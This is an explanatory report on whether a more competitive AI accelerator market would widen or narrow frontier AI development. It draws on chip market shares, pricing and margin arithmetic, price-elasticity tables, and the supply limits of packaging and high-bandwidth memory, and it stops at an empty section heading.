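# Whether a more competitive AI chip market would widen or narrow frontier AI development

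## What is the accelerator market, and what would widening or narrowing mean?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Training and running AI models consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary computer processors do slowly. Nvidia, a Californian company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally made for video games, supplies most of the world's accelerators. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei now sell or rent serious alternatives. If those alternatives keep getting better and cheaper, more companies and countries might train the most capable models, or the firms already in front might pull further ahead. The outcome also matters to governments, since some want AI developers of their own and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

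### The chips and the work they do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. The model makes predictions about a very large body of data, and after each batch the chips adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training comes later and shapes the model's skills and conduct. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and people or software score the attempts. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, usually for customers. Generating the attempts in reinforcement learning is also inference, so the distinction between a "training chip" and an "inference chip" is less clear than the names suggest.

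A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026. A company that adapts another organisation's model to handle insurance claims is not a frontier developer, even if it uses many chips.

Merchant chips are accelerators for sale to any buyer, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. In-house chips are first used in the data centres of the company that commissioned them. The main examples are Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Google and Amazon now rent these chips out, so the distinction describes a chip's origin rather than who uses it. In the spring of 2026, Google's parent Alphabet also said it would supply TPUs to selected customers for their own data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026). Most frontier developers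 rent the chips they train on rather than own them, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026).

"In-house" also overstates how much of the work a company does itself. Google designs the TPU's architecture, then Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC also makes most of Nvidia's processors.

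### Counting chips that are not alike

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports, converts its counts into H100-equivalents so that a five-year-old processor doesn't count the same as a new one. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits) divided by the H100's, which is roughly 2,000 trillion a second. Google's TPU v7, at 4,614 trillion, comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents, Amazon's Trainium2 to about two thirds of one, and the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, to about a quarter.

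The unit is useful for judging the size of a fleet, but much less useful for judging what the fleet can do. A peak rating is the most a chip can do, and chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. How long they wait depends on the whole system and the job. Rankings can change when those delays are counted. *Chips de IA* (2026), from the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that AMD's MI455X ranks above every other chip in an Epoch index of estimated inference performance that includes memory and communication. That ranking is a modeled estimate for inference, so it does not show that AMD's chip is the best one for pretraining.

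The number format also affects how chips compare. Epoch AI based an earlier version of the unit on 16-bit arithmetic, which favors chips that gain less from dropping to 8 bits. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no public 8-bit rating, so Epoch assumes its 8-bit performance is about double its 16-bit rating.

The location of the chips matters as well as their number. Large-scale training needs accelerators that work in sync over very fast links, so vendors now sell them in connected blocks: 72 GPUs in AMD's Helios system, up to 144 chips in Amazon's Trainium3 servers, and 9,216 in a pod of Google's TPU v7. Nobody would choose ten thousand H100-equivalents scattered over forty rental companies for a pretraining run, even though they add up to the same total as one cluster of ten thousand.

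### The market in late 2026

Nvidia shipped 62.5% of the major vendors' computing power from April to June 2026 and Google shipped 25.4%, according to Epoch estimates reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Amazon, AMD and Huawei each shipped less than 5%. Bloomberg Intelligence puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market higher, at 86% in both 2024 and 2025.

Epoch measures computing capacity, including the chips that Google and Amazon obtain for their own data centres. Market share normally means share of revenue, and Nvidia charges far more per unit of capacity. Epoch estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 costs roughly $38,000 to $49,000.

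Capacity is the better guide to who can train large models, but revenue is more useful for judging who has money for the next generation of chips and for reserving factory space. Nvidia is far ahead on revenue. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Broadcom's AI chips brought in $16.7 billion in the three months to August. AMD's whole data-centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors, brought in $8.5 billion in the three months to September.

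Nvidia's share has fallen only slightly. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts it at 65.5% in the same unit, which makes the drop three points over half a year, though Epoch warns of significant uncertainty in its data. Nvidia's share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

Nvidia has a smaller share of contracts for the next few years. In November 2026 Michael Cembalest, who heads market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, added up the computing agreements that leading AI developers have announced for 2026 and later. According to NDTV Profit's report on his paper, Nvidia's share of these agreements had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. Cembalest has since revised the figure to 28%, or 12.11 gigawatts, according to Exame.

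| Designer or platform | Shipped, Oct–Dec 2025 | Shipped, Apr–Jun 2026 | Announced agreements, 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5% | 62.5% | 28% |
| Google (TPU) | 21.6% | 25.4% | 14% |
| AMD | 5.0% | 4.1% | 18% |
| Amazon (Trainium) | 4.9% | 4.6% | 16% |
| Huawei | 2.9% | 3.2% | none listed |
| Other custom chips with Broadcom | not counted | not counted | 23% |
| Cerebras | not counted | not counted | 2% |

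The last column counts announced electrical power for only the big AI laboratories, so it does not forecast the other two columns. Some of the announced sites do not yet exist, and two systems that draw the same power can do very different amounts of work. The "more than 80%" appears to be Nvidia's 83% share of past AI chip revenue, so the supposed fall from 80% to 39% (or 28%) compares money received with gigawatts promised. AMD's 8 gigawatts match just two contracts, 6 with OpenAI and up to 2 with Anthropic, so one cancellation would change the column substantially. The column shows only that the largest buyers are now willing to plan around chips that make up a small part of today's shipments.

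Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO*. The effect on supply looks negligible. The board expected customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption, and Nvidia had already committed $390 billion to future supply and capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier.

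### Three meanings of "more competitive"

When people talk about a more competitive chip market, they often mean one where the same performance costs less. Nvidia has room to cut prices, because its gross margin is about 75%, which means its products sell on average for about four times what they cost to make. Epoch estimates Broadcom's margin on TPUs at around 60%, which implies a price of about two and a half times cost. If competition forced Nvidia down to that margin and its costs didn't change, its prices would fall by 37.5%. This estimate is rough because the 75% margin covers everything Nvidia sells.

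So far prices have risen rather than fallen. In August 2026 some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned that servers with its AI chips would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. A seller with competitors can still raise prices while chips are scarce. Amazon's cheaper in-house chips may not lower prices for outside developers either. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that each Trainium2 costs Amazon around $4,000, which Epoch considers plausible. An H100 has one and a half times the rated speed but costs more than $20,000. Amazon sets the price developers pay to rent Trainium2, and may prefer to keep the savings rather than pass them on.

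Competition can also mean more suppliers to choose from, even if prices don't change. A developer that Nvidia serves last can then buy from another supplier, if that supplier has chips to deliver and the developer's software runs on them. The developer may also need a supplier willing to guarantee its debts. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion financing of chips for Anthropic, while Nvidia limits its support to 25% of a project's cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, thinks many "neoclouds", the smaller companies that rent out accelerators, would lose access to capital without such a guarantor. If a supplier guarantees only its largest customers' loans, it widens the choice for those customers but for few others.

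The remaining sense is more chips in total. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, in the Croatian magazine Mreža, reports Epoch's estimate that the stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, under Nvidia's dominance. Vendors sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Another chip designer adds to the total only if factories make more chips, rather than making a TPU in place of an Nvidia GPU. Most designers rely on the same advanced wafers, packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor).

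Prices can rise even as the number of suppliers and the supply of chips grow. In 2026, buyers got more of both, but many also paid more for Nvidia servers.

### Four meanings of "wider"

In the simplest sense, frontier AI development widens when more organisations can train a model close to the best available at the time. For example, cheaper chips might raise the number of such organisations from five to eight.

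The distance between developers is separate from the number of developers. It can be measured as the months a follower needs to match what the leader had already achieved, or as the difference in their performance on the same tests on the same day. The number of developers can rise while the distance grows, if the newcomers all stay well behind a leader who is speeding up. The number can also stay at five while the fifth developer catches up with the first.

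Governments tend to care about the number of countries with a frontier developer. Three new laboratories in San Francisco would not help a government in Europe or the Gulf that wants a model under its own jurisdiction. Conversely, one state-backed laboratory could add a country to the count while two private laboratories elsewhere stop developing frontier models.

Finally, frontier AI is wider in a looser sense when more people can use strong models. Cheaper inference directly increases access, as do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. But use can spread to a billion people while the number of organisations that decide how to train the models stays at three, which would do little to reassure someone worried about concentrated power.

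Narrowing is the reverse of each of these, and one fall in chip prices could push them in opposite directions. Suppose inference becomes very cheap. Use widens because more people can afford strong models, but the gap between developers also grows because the leader spends what it saves on serving customers on a bigger training run.

### The answers in dispute

One answer is that competition would widen frontier AI development. Computing is a large part of the cost of a frontier model, so with lower prices and more sellers, developers and perhaps countries that now cannot afford or obtain enough chips could build frontier models.

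The opposing view is that a more competitive chip market would narrow frontier AI development. The leading developers can buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, and some of them design the competing chips or get priority access to them. The computing power needed to stay at the frontier would therefore rise faster than newcomers could match.

A third view is that factory capacity, electricity, capital, data and experienced researchers determine who trains frontier models, and that which company sells the chips makes little difference.

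## Do cheaper chips make frontier training cheaper or more expensive?

Cheaper chips lower the cost of training any given model, but they may not lower the cost of training a frontier model. The leading developers also pay the lower price and may respond by training much bigger models.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the problem with a short chain of functions. A developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a number of operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into the performance of the finished model, p = f_a(b). Put together:

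p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how often a language model predicts the next word correctly. The tasks a model can do for a user also depend on performance, but less smoothly, because a small gain in prediction sometimes brings a new skill. The formula also holds only if the developer has enough training data and engineers who can run the job.

Competition between chip suppliers would affect f_h, since each dollar would buy more operations. A developer could then reach a given performance with less money (the access effect) or a higher performance with the same money (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had earlier described both effects for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They examined the intuition that algorithms that learn from fewer examples would erode the advantage of data-rich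 companies, and concluded that it is only partly right.

The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite. The cost fell because both algorithms and hardware improved. By 2021, though, a classifier with that accuracy was far from the frontier.

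Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on computing for a training run and a newcomer spends $100 million. If the price of computing halves, the newcomer can afford a run that would have cost $200 million and the leader one that would have cost $2 billion, so the leader still has ten times as much computing.

Cheaper chips don't shorten the time by which a newcomer lags behind the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's computing is about 17 months behind. Halving the price of chips brings both developers' next models forward by about five months.

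How the performance gap changes depends on the shape of f_a. If every doubling of computing adds the same amount of performance, the gap stays the same. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the gap shrinks, even though the leader still has ten times as much computing.

Tucker and colleagues model an efficiency gain as either multiplying everyone's data by a constant or adding a constant amount to everyone's data. A price cut works like the first, and a grant of free computing works like the second. If the leader and the newcomer above each received another $100 million of computing at the old price, the leader's advantage would fall from ten to one to 5.5 to one. A government that wants to help newcomers would therefore get more from giving them chips than from making chips cheaper for everyone.

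All this assumes that everyone gets the same price cut. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is true of companies that design their own chips, because their internal teams probably pay less and get access earlier. A price cut that mostly reaches those companies widens the gap even if nobody changes their budget.

### How the leader responds to lower prices

The example's least realistic assumption is that budgets stay fixed. When something gets cheaper, buyers usually buy more of it, sometimes so much more that their total spending rises.

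Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the amount of computing bought is proportional to the price to the power of −ε, total spending is proportional to the price to the power of 1 − ε. If the price halves and the leader's ε is 1.5, the leader buys 2.83 times as much computing and spends 1.41 times as much money. A newcomer on a fixed budget gets twice as much computing. Both can train better models, but the ratio of the leader's computing to the newcomer's rises by about 41%.

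| Leader's ε | Leader's spending | Leader's computing | Newcomer's computing | Leader's advantage, from 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71× | 1.41× | 2× | 7.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1× | 2× | 2× | 10 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41× | 2.83× | 2× | 14.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 2× | 4× | 2× | 20 to 1 |

If ε is below 1, the leader keeps part of the saving and the newcomer narrows the gap. That could happen if the leader were short of something other than chips, such as electricity, good data or engineers who can keep a larger cluster working.

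Nobody knows what ε is, and the historical record doesn't settle it, because spending on training would have risen even without a fall in prices. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPUs doubled in price-performance about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that large developers also doubled their investment in training computing about every two years. If falling prices had caused all of that extra spending, ε would be 2. But over the same years researchers discovered that larger training runs reliably gave better models, and investors became willing to pay for them.

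This method can mislead badly. In 2026, Nvidia's servers became more expensive and customers bought more of them, which, taken literally, would mean that higher prices increase demand. Jensen Huang said in August that supply, not demand, was limiting Nvidia's growth (Fortune, 2026). When customers cannot buy as much as they want, sales mostly reflect how much the factories made.

There is reason to expect ε to be fairly high among the leaders. Tucker and colleagues point out that better performance is worth more to a company with more products to put the model in and more customers to sell them to. A model that increases user engagement by 5% earns far more for a company with a billion users than for one with a million. So a leader can justify spending its savings from cheaper chips on a bigger training run when a small company can't.

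Limits on financing have the opposite effect. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that already spends all the money it can raise will spend about the same after a price cut and get more chips, so its ε is about 1.

The newcomer's budget may also respond to lower prices. An investor who would never put $1 billion into an unproven laboratory might put in $500 million. If price cuts bring in enough such investors, the newcomer's ε exceeds the leader's and the gap closes. The table's fixed budget for the newcomer is therefore a rather pessimistic assumption about capital markets.

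### Sutton's theory of rising fixed costs

The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers an explanation of why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. It deals with costs that a company must pay to compete and cannot recover if it leaves. In some industries, technology sets those costs. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger market has room for more plants. In the simplest version of the theory, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of market size to entry cost. Halving the entry cost would therefore raise the number of firms by 41%, say from five to seven.

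In other industries, companies choose how large their sunk costs are. Sutton called these costs endogenous. A soft-drink maker can win customers by advertising more, and the larger the market, the more a successful campaign is worth. Market growth then leads to bigger campaigns instead of more companies.

Cheaper chips won't bring in many new frontier developers if training budgets grow with the market, as advertising budgets do in the soft-drink industry. Cheaper chips lower the cost of serving customers, which expands the market for AI and makes a better model worth more. Rivals would then raise their training budgets until the extra profit is gone.

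Some of this fits frontier training well. A training run costs the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion, and the money can't be recovered if the model disappoints. Spending has also escalated. Pilz and colleagues cite a computing cost of about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported cost of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

But Sutton's argument depends on many buyers switching to the better product, and many AI customers don't need the best model. Pilz and colleagues list small models that were well behind GPT-4 on general tests but ahead of it in finance, coding assistance or role-play. Some developers can survive in such niches, although that doesn't make them frontier developers.

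The argument also works best when improving quality raises fixed costs without raising the cost of serving each customer. A larger AI model usually costs more to run per answer, so its developer cannot undercut everyone else on price. After a training run, the owner has used up months of computing time but can still use the chips for inference or rent them out, so the chips are not a sunk cost in the way an advertising campaign is.

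Frontier training therefore looks like a partial case of Sutton's theory. The theory predicts a limit on how far the number of leading companies can rise as a market grows. It doesn't predict that cheaper chips alone would reduce five leaders to three. That would happen only if some leaders raised their spending beyond what the others could match, or got chips at a lower price than the others.

### What a price war would save

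Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges about four times its costs. If competition pushed the margin down to 50% and Nvidia's costs stayed the same, it would charge twice its costs, and its prices would halve. That is a severe test, because the margin would fall well below Broadcom's estimated 60%.

Nvidia's margin may already be slipping. It was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company expects 71% to 72% the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). A falling margin doesn't have to mean cheaper chips, though. If Nvidia's costs rose by 14% and its prices stayed the same, its margin would fall from 75% to 71.5%. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, had warned a year earlier that input costs were rising, according to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*.

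Chips are also only part of the cost of a data centre. The industry measures large sites by their electrical power, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In August 2025, Huang said on Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. He still put the cost of the whole site at $50 billion in October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

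If Nvidia's prices fall by half, the $35 billion becomes $17.5 billion and the site costs $32.5 billion instead of $50 billion. That is a saving of 35%, so each dollar spent on the site buys about 1.5 times as much computing.

Nvidia has an interest in customers thinking that data centres are expensive and that its own share of the cost is large, so another estimate is useful. In late 2025, the brokerage Bernstein estimated only $35 billion for an entire site, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). By June 2026, its estimate for a site with Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, was $47.3 billion, according to 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, written for the Chinese financial website Wallstreetcn. Of that, $32.3 billion was for racks of computing equipment and about $15 billion was for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

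The June estimate puts the cost of each rack at about $9.1 million, of which the 72 GPUs account for $3.96 million. Memory and storage cost another $3.2 million, and most of the rest goes on networking. Nvidia buys memory from other companies at prices that Bernstein expects to keep climbing, so competition from AMD or Google would not necessarily lower that cost. Halving the price of the GPUs alone would cut the cost of the whole site by only 15%.

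| Estimate | What halves in price | Site before | Site after | Saving | Months of frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All Nvidia equipment ($35bn) | $50bn | $32.5bn | 35% | 3.2 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Complete racks ($32.3bn) | $47.3bn | $31.2bn | 34% | 3.1 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | GPUs alone (about $14.1bn) | $47.3bn | $40.3bn | 15% | 1.2 |

The last column gives the time in which frontier training computing, growing fivefold a year, would use up the saving.

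At current prices, switching chip suppliers would cut the cost per gigawatt by at most about 12%, based on Bernstein's October 2026 estimates. These range from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt depending on the chip, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Vera Rubin is the most expensive, and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, is among the cheaper ones. The cheapest site may not provide the cheapest computing, because some chips do more work per gigawatt than others. The October estimate for Vera Rubin is almost $8 billion below the June one, which suggests that all these numbers are rough.

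Chips account for a larger share of yearly costs than of purchase costs, because they wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell systems costs about $8.5 billion a year. In its model, a year's use of servers and networking costs 24% of their purchase price, including the cost of capital, while a year's use of the building costs 13%. Applying those rates to Nvidia's $35 billion and the remaining $15 billion gives a yearly capital cost of $10.4 billion. Halving the price of the equipment cuts that by 41%, to $6.2 billion. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion a year under the model's assumptions, which hardly changes the result.

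In the same model, the site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Stronger competition should bring better chips to market sooner, which makes existing chips lose value sooner. A leader that must replace its chips every three years to keep up would then pay more each year, even as the price of a unit of computing falls. Newcomers might benefit somewhat, since they could buy or rent the chips that leaders no longer want.

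### Growth in training costs

If a price war somehow halved the cost of everything in a computing budget, the saving would offset about five months of growth in frontier training. In another Epoch series, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a halving would offset seven months of growth. A site's capacity is not the same as the computing used in one training run, but on either measure a newcomer would have little time to catch up.

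An ordinary product upgrade can save buyers about as much as they would save if Nvidia halved its prices. A Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the rated speed of a Blackwell rack. Bernstein estimates that the cost of a rack and its share of the site rises from about $5.9 million to $13.3 million, so each unit of rated speed gets about 36% cheaper. Frontier developers have had savings of this kind with every generation of chips, but the cost of a frontier model has kept going up.

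Competition could also speed up chip improvement, and the gains would compound. If price-performance doubled every 18 months instead of every two years, a dollar would buy about 1.6 times as much computing after four years as it would have at the slower pace. At fivefold growth a year, the computing used for frontier training increases by the same factor in three and a half months.

Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their breakdown covers a few large models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra:

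| Part of development cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% |
| AI accelerators | 23–32% |
| Other server components | 15–22% |
| Networking between servers | 9–13% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

With those shares, halving the price of accelerators alone would have cut the cost of developing a model by only 12% to 16%. The shares describe models released up to 2023. Epoch's model of a gigawatt site has more recent hardware and energy costs but leaves out researchers' pay. If spending on computing has grown faster than pay since 2023, a fall in chip prices would matter more today than it would have for GPT-4. A newcomer would still have to hire people who know how to train such a model. Cheaper chips would not lower those people's pay and could raise it, because more laboratories could afford chips and would compete for the same researchers.

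### When followers catch up

The leader's advantage lasts only while extra performance is useful. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. A company that spends a thousand times more on that problem today gains almost nothing, while each fall in the price of computing lets more people reach the same level. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. The limit can be practical as well as technical. For example, a voice-controlled appliance that recognises twenty commands would be no more useful if it also understood rare words.

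Ceilings probably help most in narrow uses of AI. A general model that people want to use for research, programming and running a company has no obvious ceiling. Tucker and colleagues add that the last small improvement before a ceiling can be worth a lot, particularly if other systems depend on the output. A slightly better model may be worth nearly any price to a lawyer, a trader or anyone else who has to beat an opponent. A leader may also have locked in its customers before the others catch up, for example by building its model into office software they already use.

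Better algorithms can help followers more than cheaper chips do. In image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, much faster than hardware prices fell. Better algorithms raise f_a in the formula, so they have both an access effect and a performance effect, as cheaper chips do. If everyone knows a method, the leader stays ahead. But algorithms, unlike chips, can spread at almost no cost, and the leader may be the last to learn of a discovery made at a university or small laboratory.

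This works only if people publish their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that frontier developers increasingly keep new methods secret until employees change jobs or someone else discovers them too. A secret method raises f_a only for the developer that has it, which widens the gap.

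Newcomers can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model. After Meta released the parameters of Llama 2 in 2023, anyone with modest computing could build on a model that had cost Meta far more to train. Like the grant of free computing described earlier, this helps developers with the fewest resources the most. But it depends entirely on a developer with a large budget giving its work away, and newcomers still need chips and money to go beyond the level of the released model.

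Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays for the answers and a smaller training run, but avoids much of the trial and error that the leader paid for. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both generating the answers and training on them. The leader can make distillation harder by limiting access or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but cannot stop it completely while selling the model to the public.

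Both shortcuts reduce the return on the leader's investment. If a follower can reproduce most of a $1 billion model for a small fraction of the price, a leader has less reason to spend the next $2 billion, and the escalation in Sutton's theory slows. Followers who depend on copying would then have less to copy. A leader can avoid some of this loss by keeping its best model private and using it internally, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

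## Would more chip designers mean more chips?

The price calculations so far are based on the assumption that a developer can buy as many chips as it can pay for, but in 2026 many couldn't. If factories are already making all the chips they can, a new chip designer has to take manufacturing slots from other customers, and the world may end up with about as much computing power as it would have had anyway.

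### From wafer to rack

An AI chip starts as a pattern printed on a wafer, a disc of silicon that the factory cuts into individual chips. TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on it.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack memory chips so that the processor can fetch data much faster than from ordinary memory.

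Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections. TSMC's factory in Arizona can make advanced processors, but the company has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

Testing comes next, and takes three to four times as long for Nvidia's Blackwell chips as it did for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Server makers then mount the packages on boards and build racks with networking, power supplies and cooling. TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. An extra order would therefore take about four months even if every factory had room.

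Epoch estimates how much of the world's supply went to the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

| Input | Main suppliers | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | over 90% |

Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most advanced wafers, so in 2025 an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging have few other uses, and making more of either requires new production lines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest input until early 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging capacity, and memory became the main limit. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly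 all the world's HBM, after American export controls had shut out Chinese buyers.

Wafers have since become scarce too, earlier than some forecasters expected. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity in its two newest processes as well as in packaging. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) had predicted that packaging and HBM would limit AI chip production through 2027, and that wafers would do so only after that.

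### How suppliers divide up scarce capacity

Designers tell their suppliers how much they expect to need, often years ahead, and the suppliers decide how much to build. Contracts then reserve the output.

In October 2026, SK Hynix had long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under discussion, its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*. Customers had asked for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in iNews24's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. SK Hynix had already settled volumes and prices for 2027. The agreements typically last five years and include deposits to deter customers from reserving memory and not buying it.

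SK Hynix also checks its customers' finances, access to funding and other supplies before it builds for them. A start-up with an excellent design could fail all these checks. A company can't use memory if it has nowhere to package its chips, so a supplier has good reason to prefer a customer that has already arranged everything else.

Nvidia can make larger purchase commitments than anyone else. According to Tom's Hardware, it has committed $390 billion to supplies and capacity, of which $203 billion falls in the fiscal year starting in early 2027. At its latest quarterly rate, AMD's whole data-centre business would bring in $34 billion a year, about a sixth of that $203 billion. Suppliers can safely build a factory to meet Nvidia's commitment, but AMD would have to grow several times over to make a similar commitment.

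Large customers can also pay to expand production. Some have offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Nvidia has agreements worth almost $3 billion with Amkor, an American packaging company, and is putting billions more into packaging at the Taiwanese company SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Kinsus makes the boards underneath the packages, and the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia is due to grow more than 3.5 times.

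A newer chip designer can gain priority with manufacturers if it has a rich owner. Chen reports that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, got more capacity in TSMC's 3-nanometre process as Amazon sent more chip designs to production, although Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity. Mint reports that SK Hynix has also been approached about memory for Anthropic's planned accelerator. About 150 companies are developing AI chips, and few have a backer as rich as Amazon.

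### Who has booked the packaging lines

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so these figures come from analysts and the Taiwanese press:

| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 |

The last two rows come from different estimates and don't fit together well, since one has capacity about doubling during 2027 and the other has it doubling over two years. Packaging capacity is growing fast on either estimate. In July 2026, after capacity had grown nearly fivefold in two years and was still growing, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called it "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

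Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's 2026 advanced packaging capacity, followed by Broadcom and AMD, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. For 2027, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Broadcom and MediaTek, which both help Google make TPUs, would together need 393,000 of those wafers, or 18%. Nvidia would need 400,000 more than it used in 2026, an increase slightly larger than Broadcom and MediaTek's combined demand.

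AMD could take about a fifth of the 2027 total, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. Part of this big increase is for ordinary server processors, which now use advanced packaging too. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects demand for these processors to raise AMD's share at Nvidia's expense. A shift in packaging from Nvidia to AMD could therefore mean fewer accelerators.

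### When a new designer takes a slot

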